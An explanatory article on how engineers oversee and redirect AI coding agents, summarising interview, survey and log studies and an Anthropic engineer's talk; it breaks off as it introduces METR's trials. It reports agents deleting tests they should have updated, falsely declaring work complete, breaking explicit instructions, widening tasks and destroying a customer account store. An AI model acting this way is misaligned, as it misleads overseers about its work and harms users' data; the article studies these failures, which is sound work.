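# Human oversight of AI-assisted engineering: when skilled experts must step in and redirect the AI

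## What it means for an engineer to redirect an AI agent

Human oversight of AI-assisted engineering is the work people do to keep AI systems correct and safe while those systems carry out engineering tasks. The subject took its current form around 2025, when software developers went from accepting occasional lines of suggested code to handing over whole tasks to programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These programs are AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, to reach a goal a person has set. A tool that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) made the same distinction in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* when they chose which developers to interview.

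AI agents now do a good deal of engineering work without trouble, but on some problems they go wrong, and someone has to notice and step in. An engineer redirects an agent by correcting its diagnosis of the problem, its approach, or the scope of its work.

### A working session

A session starts with a prompt, a written request in ordinary language. The agent is built around a language model, an AI system that produces text. The model writes out a step, such as a search through the project's files. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the outcome, and the model then writes the next step. One request can lead to hundreds of these steps. The agent sometimes asks a question or requests permission for an action, though with some settings it hardly ever does. At the end it delivers a result, usually a list of the changed lines, a short summary, and the outcome of any tests it ran.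 A test is a small program that runs a piece of the software and checks whether it does what it should.

What engineers do while the agent works varies a lot. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them diagram their workflow. Some read the agent's output as it appeared. Others left it running and instructed a second agent, or watched YouTube. When the finished work was wrong, they sent the agent a correction or fixed the code by hand, the latter mostly for changes small enough that explaining them would have taken longer.

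An invented case shows when an engineer might need to redirect an agent. An online shop occasionally charges a customer twice for one order. An engineer gives the complaints to an agent and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code, finds that the checkout page lets a customer press "Pay" twice in quick succession, and concludes that impatient customers are causing the double charges. It changes the page to disable the button after one press and writes a test that presses the button twice and checks that the page sends only one payment request. Then it runs every test in the project, and all of them pass.

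The engineer reads the summary and doubts the diagnosis. The complaints came in clusters, on afternoons when the company that processes the shop's card payments was slow to answer, and double-clicking would not cluster like that. The engineer also knows that the shop's server repeats a payment request when no answer arrives within five seconds. If the first request was only slow, both go through. The engineer writes back that the duplicates come from the server's repeat attempts, not from the button, and tells the agent to undo the page change and attach the same identifier to every payment attempt for an order, so that the payment company can recognise a repeat and ignore it. A few minutes later the agent has made these changes and added a test that imitates a slow reply.

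The agent did nearly all the typing, before and after the correction. The engineer supplied two or three sentences based on domain expertise, meaning an understanding of the problem and the system. The prompt contained nothing about slow afternoons, and the agent had not looked for them.

### Redirection, approval, review and prompting

Four activities in that session are easy to run together.

| Term | What the engineer does | In the double-charge case |
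|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Sets the agent a goal | "Some customers pay twice. Find the cause and fix it." |
| Approval | Allows or refuses a single action the agent asks to take | Lets the agent edit the checkout page |
| Review | Checks finished work before accepting it | Reads the summary, the changed lines and the test results |
| Redirection | Corrects the agent's diagnosis, approach or scope | Points the agent from the button to the server's repeat attempts |

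In the example, the agent's diagnosis was wrong. An agent can instead find the right cause but choose the wrong fix. Suppose it had found the repeat attempts and then proposed a nightly job to refund the duplicates. Customers would still see two charges on their statements until the next morning. Or suppose it had fixed the repeat attempts but also rewritten the shop's refund code. It would then have exceeded the scope of its task, which is a common complaint. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads, in which developers described agents that widened a task on their own; one developer held that work outside the plan is a problem even when it looks reasonable by itself.

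Redirection is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary prompting, because an engineer usually does both by typing a message. "Now translate the checkout page into French" is only prompting, since it gives the agent a new task and corrects nothing. "It's still broken" falls somewhere in between, because it reports a failure but leaves the diagnosis to the agent. (One developer whom Park and colleagues observed found that such a message is usually enough for a plain bug.) An engineer who repairs the code by hand is doing the work and has stopped directing the agent for the moment. Review often leads to redirection, but it can also end in acceptance, and an engineer can redirect long before there is anything to review, for example after reading a plan that starts from the wrong cause.

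Approval is the activity people most easily mistake for control over the outcome. Suppose an engineer in a hurry handles the same bug. The agent asks to read the payment records, then to edit the checkout page, then to run the tests. Each request is sensible and harmless, so the engineer allows it. The tests pass, the engineer accepts the change, and the fix goes into production, the live system that users depend on. Two weeks later, the payment company has another slow afternoon, and customers pay twice again.

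No single approval in that sequence was a mistake, because each one only judged whether that step was safe, and every step was. The tests did not help either. The agent had written the relevant one from the same wrong diagnosis, so it could only confirm that the button now worked as the agent intended. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns more generally that agents fill in whatever intent a request leaves unstated and may modify their own tests. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern. Still, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones rather than constantly, and two more only when something risky or unexpected came up. More permission requests would not have helped the shop, but a single check-in when the agent settled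 on a cause might have.

### Four forms of oversight

Oversight, the broadest of these terms, covers everything people do to keep an agent's work correct and safe: setting limits, planning with it, watching, redirecting, approving and reviewing. The Microsoft study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, published in June 2026, is one of the first to examine what oversight involves in practice. The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewer let the developers explain what oversight meant to them and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers identified four forms of oversight from the transcripts.

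**Control set in advance** comes before any task, when developers write a file of standing instructions about the project or keep a list of things the agent must never delete. Some put a lot of time into this, others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked whatever they did. In the shop's case, a standing note about the server's repeat attempts might have made the engineer's correction unnecessary.

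**Joint planning** means working out the task with the agent before it starts. The developers drafted plans with it, questioned its choices, split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves as a guide. A wrong diagnosis is easiest to correct at this stage because there is no work to undo. It is hard to know how much to spell out, since people leave out what seems obvious to them and the agent then guesses.

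**Live monitoring**, watching the agent as it works and stepping in, was rare. Most of the developers never deliberately checked the agent's intermediate reasoning and instead noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Two said correcting an agent mid-run was inefficient and unreliable. One found that even with the right information the agent "doesn't get back on track", so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting still redirects the agent, but it discards the work done so far.

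The developers talked most about **later review**. They read through the changed code, ran tests and tried the feature out. Code they had not written took them longer to understand, and they had to review again after every correction because the agent might have altered unrelated code while fixing the part they had pointed to. Many also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

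There are good reasons to be cautious about this picture. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Most had generous budgets, so the cost of running agents hardly affected their decisions. The researchers relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and they acknowledge that their before-during-after questions shaped the division into four. The most serious limit for redirection is the size of the tasks. On production software, the developers mostly delegated jobs that an agent finished in a few dozen seconds to a minute, which left little to watch. They seldom monitored agents live, but this may reflect the short runs of summer 2025 more than how engineers behave when a run takes an afternoon.

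Other studies offer partial evidence on that question. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observed sessions and 99 survey answers, found that experienced developers actively supervised agents and refused to let them run completely on their own, though the developers did not always read the code. In 2026, Park and colleagues added waiting as a separate stage because their participants distinguished leaving the agent alone from monitoring it. Some developers on Reddit described agents that ran for days on a careful plan. In a sample of 30 of the Reddit threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about review and only 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what people write about rather than how they spend their time, but they are consistent with the Microsoft interviews.

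Agents have become better at finishing long jobs alone since those interviews, though very unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the share of research tasks agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that assignments that looked complete could still need substantial human correction.

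### Why most of the evidence comes from software

All the developers in these studies of oversight were building software, partly because agents came to that field first. They did so because a computer can check much of the work. Developers of AI systems have made large gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an article about the AI testing organisation METR, reports that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Being able to check the work by computer also makes it easier to redirect an agent. An engineer who sees the agent going wrong can discard the work, restore the earlier files in seconds and have the agent try again. Even a bad change that has reached production is often reversible,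 though the shop's customers would still want refunds.

Chip design is probably the field closest to software engineering. In November 2026, OpenAI described using its models to improve Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and circuits belonging to the chipmaker AMD. In the AMD work, the model rewrote the code that describes a circuit, then used established design tools to verify that the circuit still behaved as before, much as software agents use tests. The Jalapeño changes, however, were finally confirmed only on the finished chip, and AMD has already included some of the model's changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. A mistake found after that stage may require a new production run, whereas a software mistake would require only an update.

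In hardware, too, a design can pass automatic checks and still lack something the engineer needs. When OpenAI tested its models on two small open-source processors, the models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI suggests that part of the advantage may come from leaving out features of the originals, such as performance counters, that did little for speed on the test programs. The designs still passed the correctness checks, so an engineer who needed the counters would have had to redirect the model to include them.

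In process engineering, the design and running of chemical and industrial plants, the evidence is mostly opinion. Gavin Halse, a chemical process engineer who has worked in the industry since the 1980s, wrote on instrumentation.co.za in 2026 about a workshop for one engineering consultancy. Only a few of its engineers were pushing ahead with AI, and some sceptics thought correcting poor output took longer than doing the job properly from the start. Halse argues that plant problems rarely come down to physics and chemistry alone, because the people who run a plant affect how it behaves. He thinks an AI tool is unlikely to model those people with any certainty. If he is right, an engineer redirecting an agent in this field would often supply facts that aren't in any file, and would wait much longer than a software developer to learn whether the correction was sound.

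Structural engineering is even further from the software case, because engineers can't put up a building, watch it fail and restore the previous version. They check a design by calculation, and a calculation can be correct in every line but start from a wrong assumption about the soil, much as the shop's tests passed despite a wrong assumption about the button. The engineer has to catch the error without a failing test and redirect the agent while the design is still on paper.

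## Where AI agents go wrong and what makes engineers step in

An engineer can redirect an agent only after noticing that something is wrong, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. A program that won't start is an obvious failure, but the wrong diagnosis in the online shop passed every test and might have gone unnoticed until the payment company's next slow afternoon.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed the errors that developers noticed. They collected logs of 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, from September 2024 to April 2026, and had a language model search them for moments when a developer objected to an agent's work or corrected it. A second pass discarded nearly half of these moments as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

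| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode could carry several labels. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often per message. Wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank as shares of the total, while the shares for agents breaking instructions and misreporting their work grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that passes its tests more than honest reporting or respect for a developer's limits, which are harder to measure. They can't fully separate the effect of better models from that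 of changes in which tools people used.

### Wrong diagnosis and wrong approach

In one of these logs, a developer's website would not build on Netlify, a hosting service, and the error messages named particular source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at the host. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors. The wrong diagnosis wasted time on workarounds, such as clearing stored files, that did not address the fault. Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of wrong diagnoses to agents acting before they had gathered enough information about the project. That figure is uncertain because the study's two human annotators agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time.

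In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks described catching an AI agent's misdiagnosis. The agent was building a Docker image, a package that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. When the build failed, the agent assumed that the settings specified the wrong type of processor and changed them. The build had actually failed because it copied in a folder of third-party code meant for a different processor. The developer had seen this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent.

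An agent can also understand the problem but choose a poor way to solve it. When another Docker build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much. During a move to new website technology, an agent tried to convert every interface component at once, instead of first converting one and connecting it to the server to see whether the new technology worked. In a third case, the agent built a component for displaying data that was far more elaborate than the project needed.

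Overcomplicated code often works, so no error message prompts anyone to act. The problems appear weeks or months later, when someone has to change the code. The Thoughtworks developer wrote that more than 20 years of programming experience had mattered most in cases like these. The examples date from early 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since, but developers still report the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of developers surveyed in August and September 2026 said they often met over-engineered solutions.

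### Work beyond the request, or against it

One developer in Tang and colleagues' logs asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape format. The agent mistook the question for a complaint and changed the format of the whole document. The developer had wanted every slide in landscape, so someone had to undo the change, and the agent still hadn't answered the question. Tang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly, along with agents that treated a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure nobody had requested. Developers were more likely to fix overreach themselves than any other kind of failure, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to roll back.

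An agent that breaks a limit can do more damage than one that does more than it was asked. Another developer wanted help adding passwordless login to a service that kept customer accounts in Amazon Cognito, an online account store. The agent's changes replaced the store and destroyed existing user data. The developer protested furiously, then found that the agent's next changes would have deleted the store again.

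Tang and colleagues rated the damage as hard to reverse in only 11 of the 16,118 episodes, and in 90.5% the developer lost only time or trust. They also report that where a log showed how the problem ended, the developer had to push back in 91% of cases and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. Those two percentages are weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, because the researchers counted an episode only if the developer had objected, which excluded most errors that agents caught and fixed on their own.

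### Missing history and false completion

Some of the information an agent needs isn't in any file. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gave an example in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at QCon London, a software conference, in March 2026. After an outage, his team writes a postmortem, a report on what happened and why. Palcuie has Claude, Anthropic's own model, draft it from the team's messages and meeting transcripts. The draft is readable and about 80% of the way to a finished report, but it tends to settle on a single root cause, when outages usually have several contributing ones. It also lacks the system's history. If a team never tested its backup database, there was a reason, and Claude can't include it unless an engineer supplies it. A postmortem that reads well but is wrong can mislead everyone who consults it later.

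False reports of success pose a different problem because engineers use these reports to spot trouble. One developer asked an agent to recheck a finished task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra network address and got an error because the database had no column for it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often declared work complete while parts were missing or broken.

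Sometimes the agent also alters the evidence. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translated six programs from C to Rust. One agent, whose job was to check the translation, deleted 21 tests it should have updated. Passing the test suite was then weaker evidence that the translation was correct, and a person had to step in.

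### The lost cache

Palcuie's talk also describes a wrong diagnosis step by step. He keeps Claude running for its users and responds when it fails. He now turns to Claude before he opens his own monitoring charts, but in March 2026 he said it could not handle outages alone, although he expected this might change.

The case depends on how a language model produces text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to choose the next one it uses every token so far, in both the user's prompt and its own unfinished reply. It does this with a calculation called attention, which uses two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key roughly determines how relevant the token is to the one the model is working on, and the value holds what the token contributes. These numbers don't change as the reply grows, so servers calculate them once and keep them in memory, in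 the KV cache, instead of recalculating them for every new token.

Handling a request then takes two phases. In prefill, the servers process the whole prompt in one large parallel pass, which demands heavy computation up front, and fill the cache. In decode, they generate the reply token by token, reading from the cache. The cache can run to several gigabytes, and Palcuie calls it fragile. When it breaks, the servers have to rerun prefill for a great many prompts they had already processed, with no computing power set aside for this.

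For example, suppose the servers can prefill 1,500 prompts a minute and normally receive 1,000. A fault wipes the cached data of 1,000 conversations. In the next minute, the servers receive 2,000 prompts, half of them repeats, and 500 fail. On a chart, requests double just as errors appear, and both fall together once the repeats have cleared.

Palcuie's real charts have this shape, and every time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had gone up and the service was short of capacity, so it needed more servers.

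Requests rose and the servers could not keep up, but the lost cache had caused both the errors and the extra requests, which were mostly repeated work. Claude's answer is still a sensible reading of the chart, which would look the same in an ordinary surge of customers, when Claude's explanation would be correct. An engineer who followed the advice would add machines to handle the repeated work while the fault in the cache went unexamined. Palcuie thinks a new member of his team would be swayed by the answer immediately.

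Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A correction made in conversation doesn't change the underlying model, so a new session starts without it unless someone writes it down. His team can do that in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, and he found that such a note fixes this one situation, but it only covers caches. He wanted Claude to check, whenever two lines rise together, whether a third thing might be driving both, and he expected it to go on confusing correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations".

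Palcuie admits that people make the same mistake when they see errors begin around the time of a software release and blame the release. He recognises a lost cache because he has lived through that outage so many times in a year. His account covers one company's systems, and he doesn't say how often Claude's other diagnoses were right. Still, poor access to the model can't explain the failure, because he has unlimited use of it and sits a desk away from its researchers.

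### The New Year's Eve fraud

Palcuie had a very different experience with Claude Code on 31 December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model was returning a growing number of internal server errors, the generic messages a server sends when something has failed on its side, and Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate.

Claude queried the last hour of errors and traced them to a fault in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without anyone triggering the fault, so Claude pulled up some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts that had all begun sending 22 images at roughly the same time. Claude then found that these belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts with the same email provider and the same pattern of address. The other 3,800 had sat unused since 28 December. Somebody had opened them at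 nine a minute, which looked to Palcuie like an attempt to stay under a limit. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that it was time to stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie says he would have stopped at the first finding and filed a bug for the team responsible for that code, without calling in the account abuse team on New Year's Eve.

He explains the contrast with a loop that a US Air Force colonel devised to describe how fighter pilots win: observe, orient yourself by working out what the observations mean, decide, and act. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at observing, since it can run many queries at once and read thousands of lines of logs without tiring. Once, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months pointed Claude at the logs and found the faulty line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages. But he doesn't trust Claude to work out what the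 evidence means.

The fraud involved some interpretation too, so the division is not exact. Perhaps the more useful difference is that every finding on New Year's Eve raised a question that could be answered from Anthropic's records, such as who was sending the images. The cache chart immediately suggested a complete and plausible explanation, which left no obvious reason to run another query. Claude also had human knowledge to draw on that New Year's Eve. Palcuie had written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a shared company file listed where to find the relevant data.

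### Why developers say they step in

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers recruited over five weeks in August and September 2026. Some came through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and others through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They excluded most of the others because respondents finished the 20 to 30 minute survey in under 13 minutes, and the rest because respondents failed attention checks, submitted duplicates or identified themselves as bots. They acknowledge that this filtering may have removed some honest answers and let some fraudulent ones through.

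The respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and just over half worked as software developers or engineers. The sample is not representative, and it leaves out developers who had tried agents and given up, because every respondent was a current user. The answers are also self-reports about a typical recent month, which may differ from logs of their sessions.

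Respondents could choose several reasons for intervening:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

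Developers thus stepped in mostly because an agent was doing the wrong task or doing the task badly, and less often because it was about to do something dangerous. Yet 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Dangerous commands may be much rarer than misunderstandings, or developers may block them through permission settings before they need to step in. The survey answers don't show which explanation is right, because they record the reasons developers chose but not how often each came up.

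Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The Microsoft interviews had found little deliberate live monitoring, perhaps because agent runs were so short in summer 2025. The results may also differ because it is easier to report monitoring in a survey than to describe it in an hour-long interview.

How closely people supervise agents also depends more on the person than on the activity. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for about 2%. Most of the variation had other sources, such as developers differing in which activities they gave agents more autonomy.

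### Interruptions and clarifying questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on logs of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic divided into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

New users let Claude run without approving any individual action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to break in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong.

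Anthropic gives other possible explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time also required approval for each action, which pushed newcomers towards that style. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the default on several of its plans now lets Claude work for longer without manual review, so the figures for new users reflect the earlier default.

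Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, since privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions. The most common reason, at 32%, was that the user needed to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions did not involve an error. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

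Agents also stop on their own. Claude paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. An agent that asks at the right moment spares the engineer from having to notice the problem, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong times.

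*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer questions from agents than Anthropic did. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%, whereas Anthropic reported more questions than interruptions. The open-source sessions come from different users and later months, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. The evidence that agents know when to ask is therefore disputed.

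### Why an interruption rate does not measure need

It is tempting to take the 9% and the 5% as a measure of how often agents need help. An interruption, however, requires both an error and a person who notices it:

Interruption rate = (share of turns with an error) × (share of those errors noticed) × (share of noticed errors that make the user stop the agent mid-run) + interruptions for other reasons

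Take two engineers who each supervise 100 turns. The first one's agent goes wrong in 10 of them. The engineer notices 9 of the errors and stops the agent each time, an interruption rate of 9%. The second engineer's agent goes wrong in 20 turns, but the engineer notices only 5 errors and stops the agent for those, a rate of 5%. The second engineer has the lower rate and the greater need for help. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the share of errors that Claude Code's users miss.)

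When engineers intervene less often, as Anthropic's own staff did in late 2025, there may be fewer errors to catch, or people may be catching fewer of them. Tang and colleagues' logs can't separate these cases either, because a session in which the developer overlooked a mistake looks the same as one in which the agent made none. The logs also omit errors that developers fixed by hand without mentioning them, which probably makes faulty code look less common than it is.

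Interruptions also account for only a small part of the redirection that takes place. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users pushed back after the agent had finished its turn in about 46% of cases, ten times as often as they interrupted, by reporting failures, rejecting the result or correcting it. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, so people who leave the coding to an agent still object to its output. Baumann and colleagues note that agents seldom signal uncertainty and that errors typically surface only when a user inspects the output.

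The number of interventions also depends on the tool's design. In the project that translated programs into Rust, the agents asked for help 125 times. Another agent, which stood in for the user on routine matters such as a wrong output format, settled 96 of these requests, so only 29 reached the user. Of those 29, only six dealt with an agent that had gone off track. In ten, the user explained what the task required, and in three, the user made a design decision.

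*SWE-Together* (2026) attempts a fairer comparison by replacing the person with a simulated user. The benchmark turns recorded sessions into tasks, and the simulated user pursues the original user's goals with every agent. The benchmark scores the finished code separately from the amount of correction the agent needed, and explicit corrections count for more than gentle nudges. Two agents can therefore produce equally good code but need very different amounts of steering. Because the user stays constant, this difference reflects the agent more than a comparison between beginners and experts does. But the simulated user works from what a real developer wanted and wrote, so it is unlikely to object to mistakes that developer would have missed.

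## How much an engineer's expertise improves the outcome

Domain expertise includes both knowledge of a field and knowledge of specific systems. Anyone who has worked on online payments might suspect that a slow reply can lead to a double charge, but only someone familiar with a particular shop's server would know that it repeats a request after five seconds. Engineers who change jobs keep their understanding of payments but have to learn the new employer's server from scratch.

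Coding ability, meaning skill at reading and writing programs, is separate. The engineer in the shop wrote no code, though some coding ability helped in reading the agent's changes. Experience with the tool is also separate, since a person who has used Claude Code every day for a year may write excellent prompts and know nothing about payments. People who say that AI agents need "skilled" engineers may mean any of these, and researchers measure different ones.

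### Rating expertise from 400,000 sessions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) is the largest study, covering about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read and classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals.

Claude rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to one task, not to the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it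 mishandles at month-end.

This is close to domain expertise, although it mixes understanding of the problem with knowledge of a particular system. It probably also reflects some experience with the tool, since people learn to write precise prompts partly through practice.

A second classification judged whether the person had achieved their goal. For a *verified* success, the transcript also had to contain at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the project's code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing, or a frustrated user. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

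| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

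More than nine in ten expert sessions succeeded at least in part, though the rates of verified success were low. Much of the gap must be sessions that went well but left no hard evidence. The rows on troubled sessions matter most for redirection, because in those sessions the work has visibly gone wrong and the result depends on what the user does next. Experts recovered to a verified success nearly four times as often as novices, but still in only about one troubled session in seven.

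Anthropic also had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Most redirection concerns planning, as when the shop's engineer moved the agent from the button to the server. Domain expertise therefore affects the decisions that people still mostly make themselves.

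### Does the expertise cause the success?

Experts might bring different work, so Anthropic compared sessions that had the same kind of work, subject and month, a similar estimated value, and users who were either all in software-related occupations or all outside them. Matching by month also keeps improvements in Claude from distorting the result.

These controls can make a big difference. A typical novice prompt led Claude to take about five actions and a typical expert prompt about twelve, or 140% more. With similar controls, each step up the scale added only 9% more actions, or roughly 40% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the raw gap therefore came from what experts were working on, when, and with which model. The success rates in the table are already adjusted for differences like these.

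Comparing tasks of similar estimated value still leaves some differences between sessions. Anthropic estimated a task's value by what it would cost on a freelance marketplace, which it calls a coarse measure, and two tasks with the same price can differ a lot in difficulty. Projects also differ. Someone working in a mature project with a thousand tests can easily finish a session with passing tests, while someone working in an empty folder has no tests to pass. If people with more expertise tend to work in better-kept projects, they will have more verified successes even if they direct Claude no better.

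A more basic problem is that Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. If an engineer makes a fairly clear request and Claude gets it right the first time, the engineer looks competent and the session looks successful. If Claude misreads that request and the engineer spends an hour pasting in error messages and writing "still broken", the same engineer looks like a novice and the session looks like a failure. Luck like this would link the two ratings even if expertise had no effect on success.

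Anthropic checked its classifications. They correlated as expected with data its software records automatically, and they matched a stronger model's on most sessions. But a stronger model reading the same transcript can also be swayed by how the session went when it rates a person's expertise. Rating people on their opening request alone would be a better test.

The study also couldn't observe what happened after a session ended. Anthropic's method would probably have counted the session as a verified success when the hurried engineer accepted the fix to the shop's "Pay" button. The engineer who spotted the wrong diagnosis would have added a sign of failure to the transcript by objecting.

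Commits are also a weak measure of results. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents, and found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, commits rose by 20% and lines of code by 30%, with no statistically significant increase in completed software.

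Anthropic notes that experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the estimated value of the task was about twice as high as for novices. Novices may have been stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. That would normally make recovery harder for the experts, so their true advantage in recovering from trouble could be larger than the measured one.

Domain expertise probably makes some difference, given cases such as the Thoughtworks developer who recognised a processor mismatch on sight, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is reasonable to say that experts in the transcripts had verified success twice as often, though an unknown part of that difference comes from better projects, easier tasks and the way Claude assigned the ratings.

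### Competence, mastery and job titles

The same data are evidence against a large benefit from mastery. Intermediates' verified success rate was at least 13 percentage points higher than novices', while the rates from intermediate to expert were all within five points of each other. When work ran into trouble, the rate of at least partial success was nearly identical from intermediate upwards. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a domain gives most of the benefit. If that is correct, it weakens the case for keeping deep specialists only to steer agents.

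Another possible explanation is that the measure misses the benefits of expertise in the situations where mastery begins to matter. An intermediate user can tell as well as an expert that a program won't start. Deep experience matters more for recognizing a design that will be hard to change next year, or a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Palcuie thought that a new member of his team at Anthropic would immediately accept Claude's account of the lost cache. If that person had asked Claude for an explanation and thanked it for the answer, the session would have looked like a success. Deciding between the two explanations would require following the work for months after the session.

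Success rates also differed only modestly by occupation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers scored slightly above it. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at delegating, or may be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

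A lawyer who needs a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts understands the problem better than most programmers would, and the results suggest that Claude can now do much of the coding. The results are weaker evidence about harder software work, because the lawyer's script and an engineer's change to a payment system each count as one session, and the occupational figures are unadjusted averages over whatever work each group chose to do. Claude inferred occupations from clues in the transcript, which was possible in only about 70% of sessions. Any mistakes in those inferences would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are.

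### METR's trials of developer speed

Everyone in Anthropic's study used an agent, so it can't show what the same people would have achieved without one. METR, the AI testing organisation, instead recruited only experts and varied whether they could use AI.

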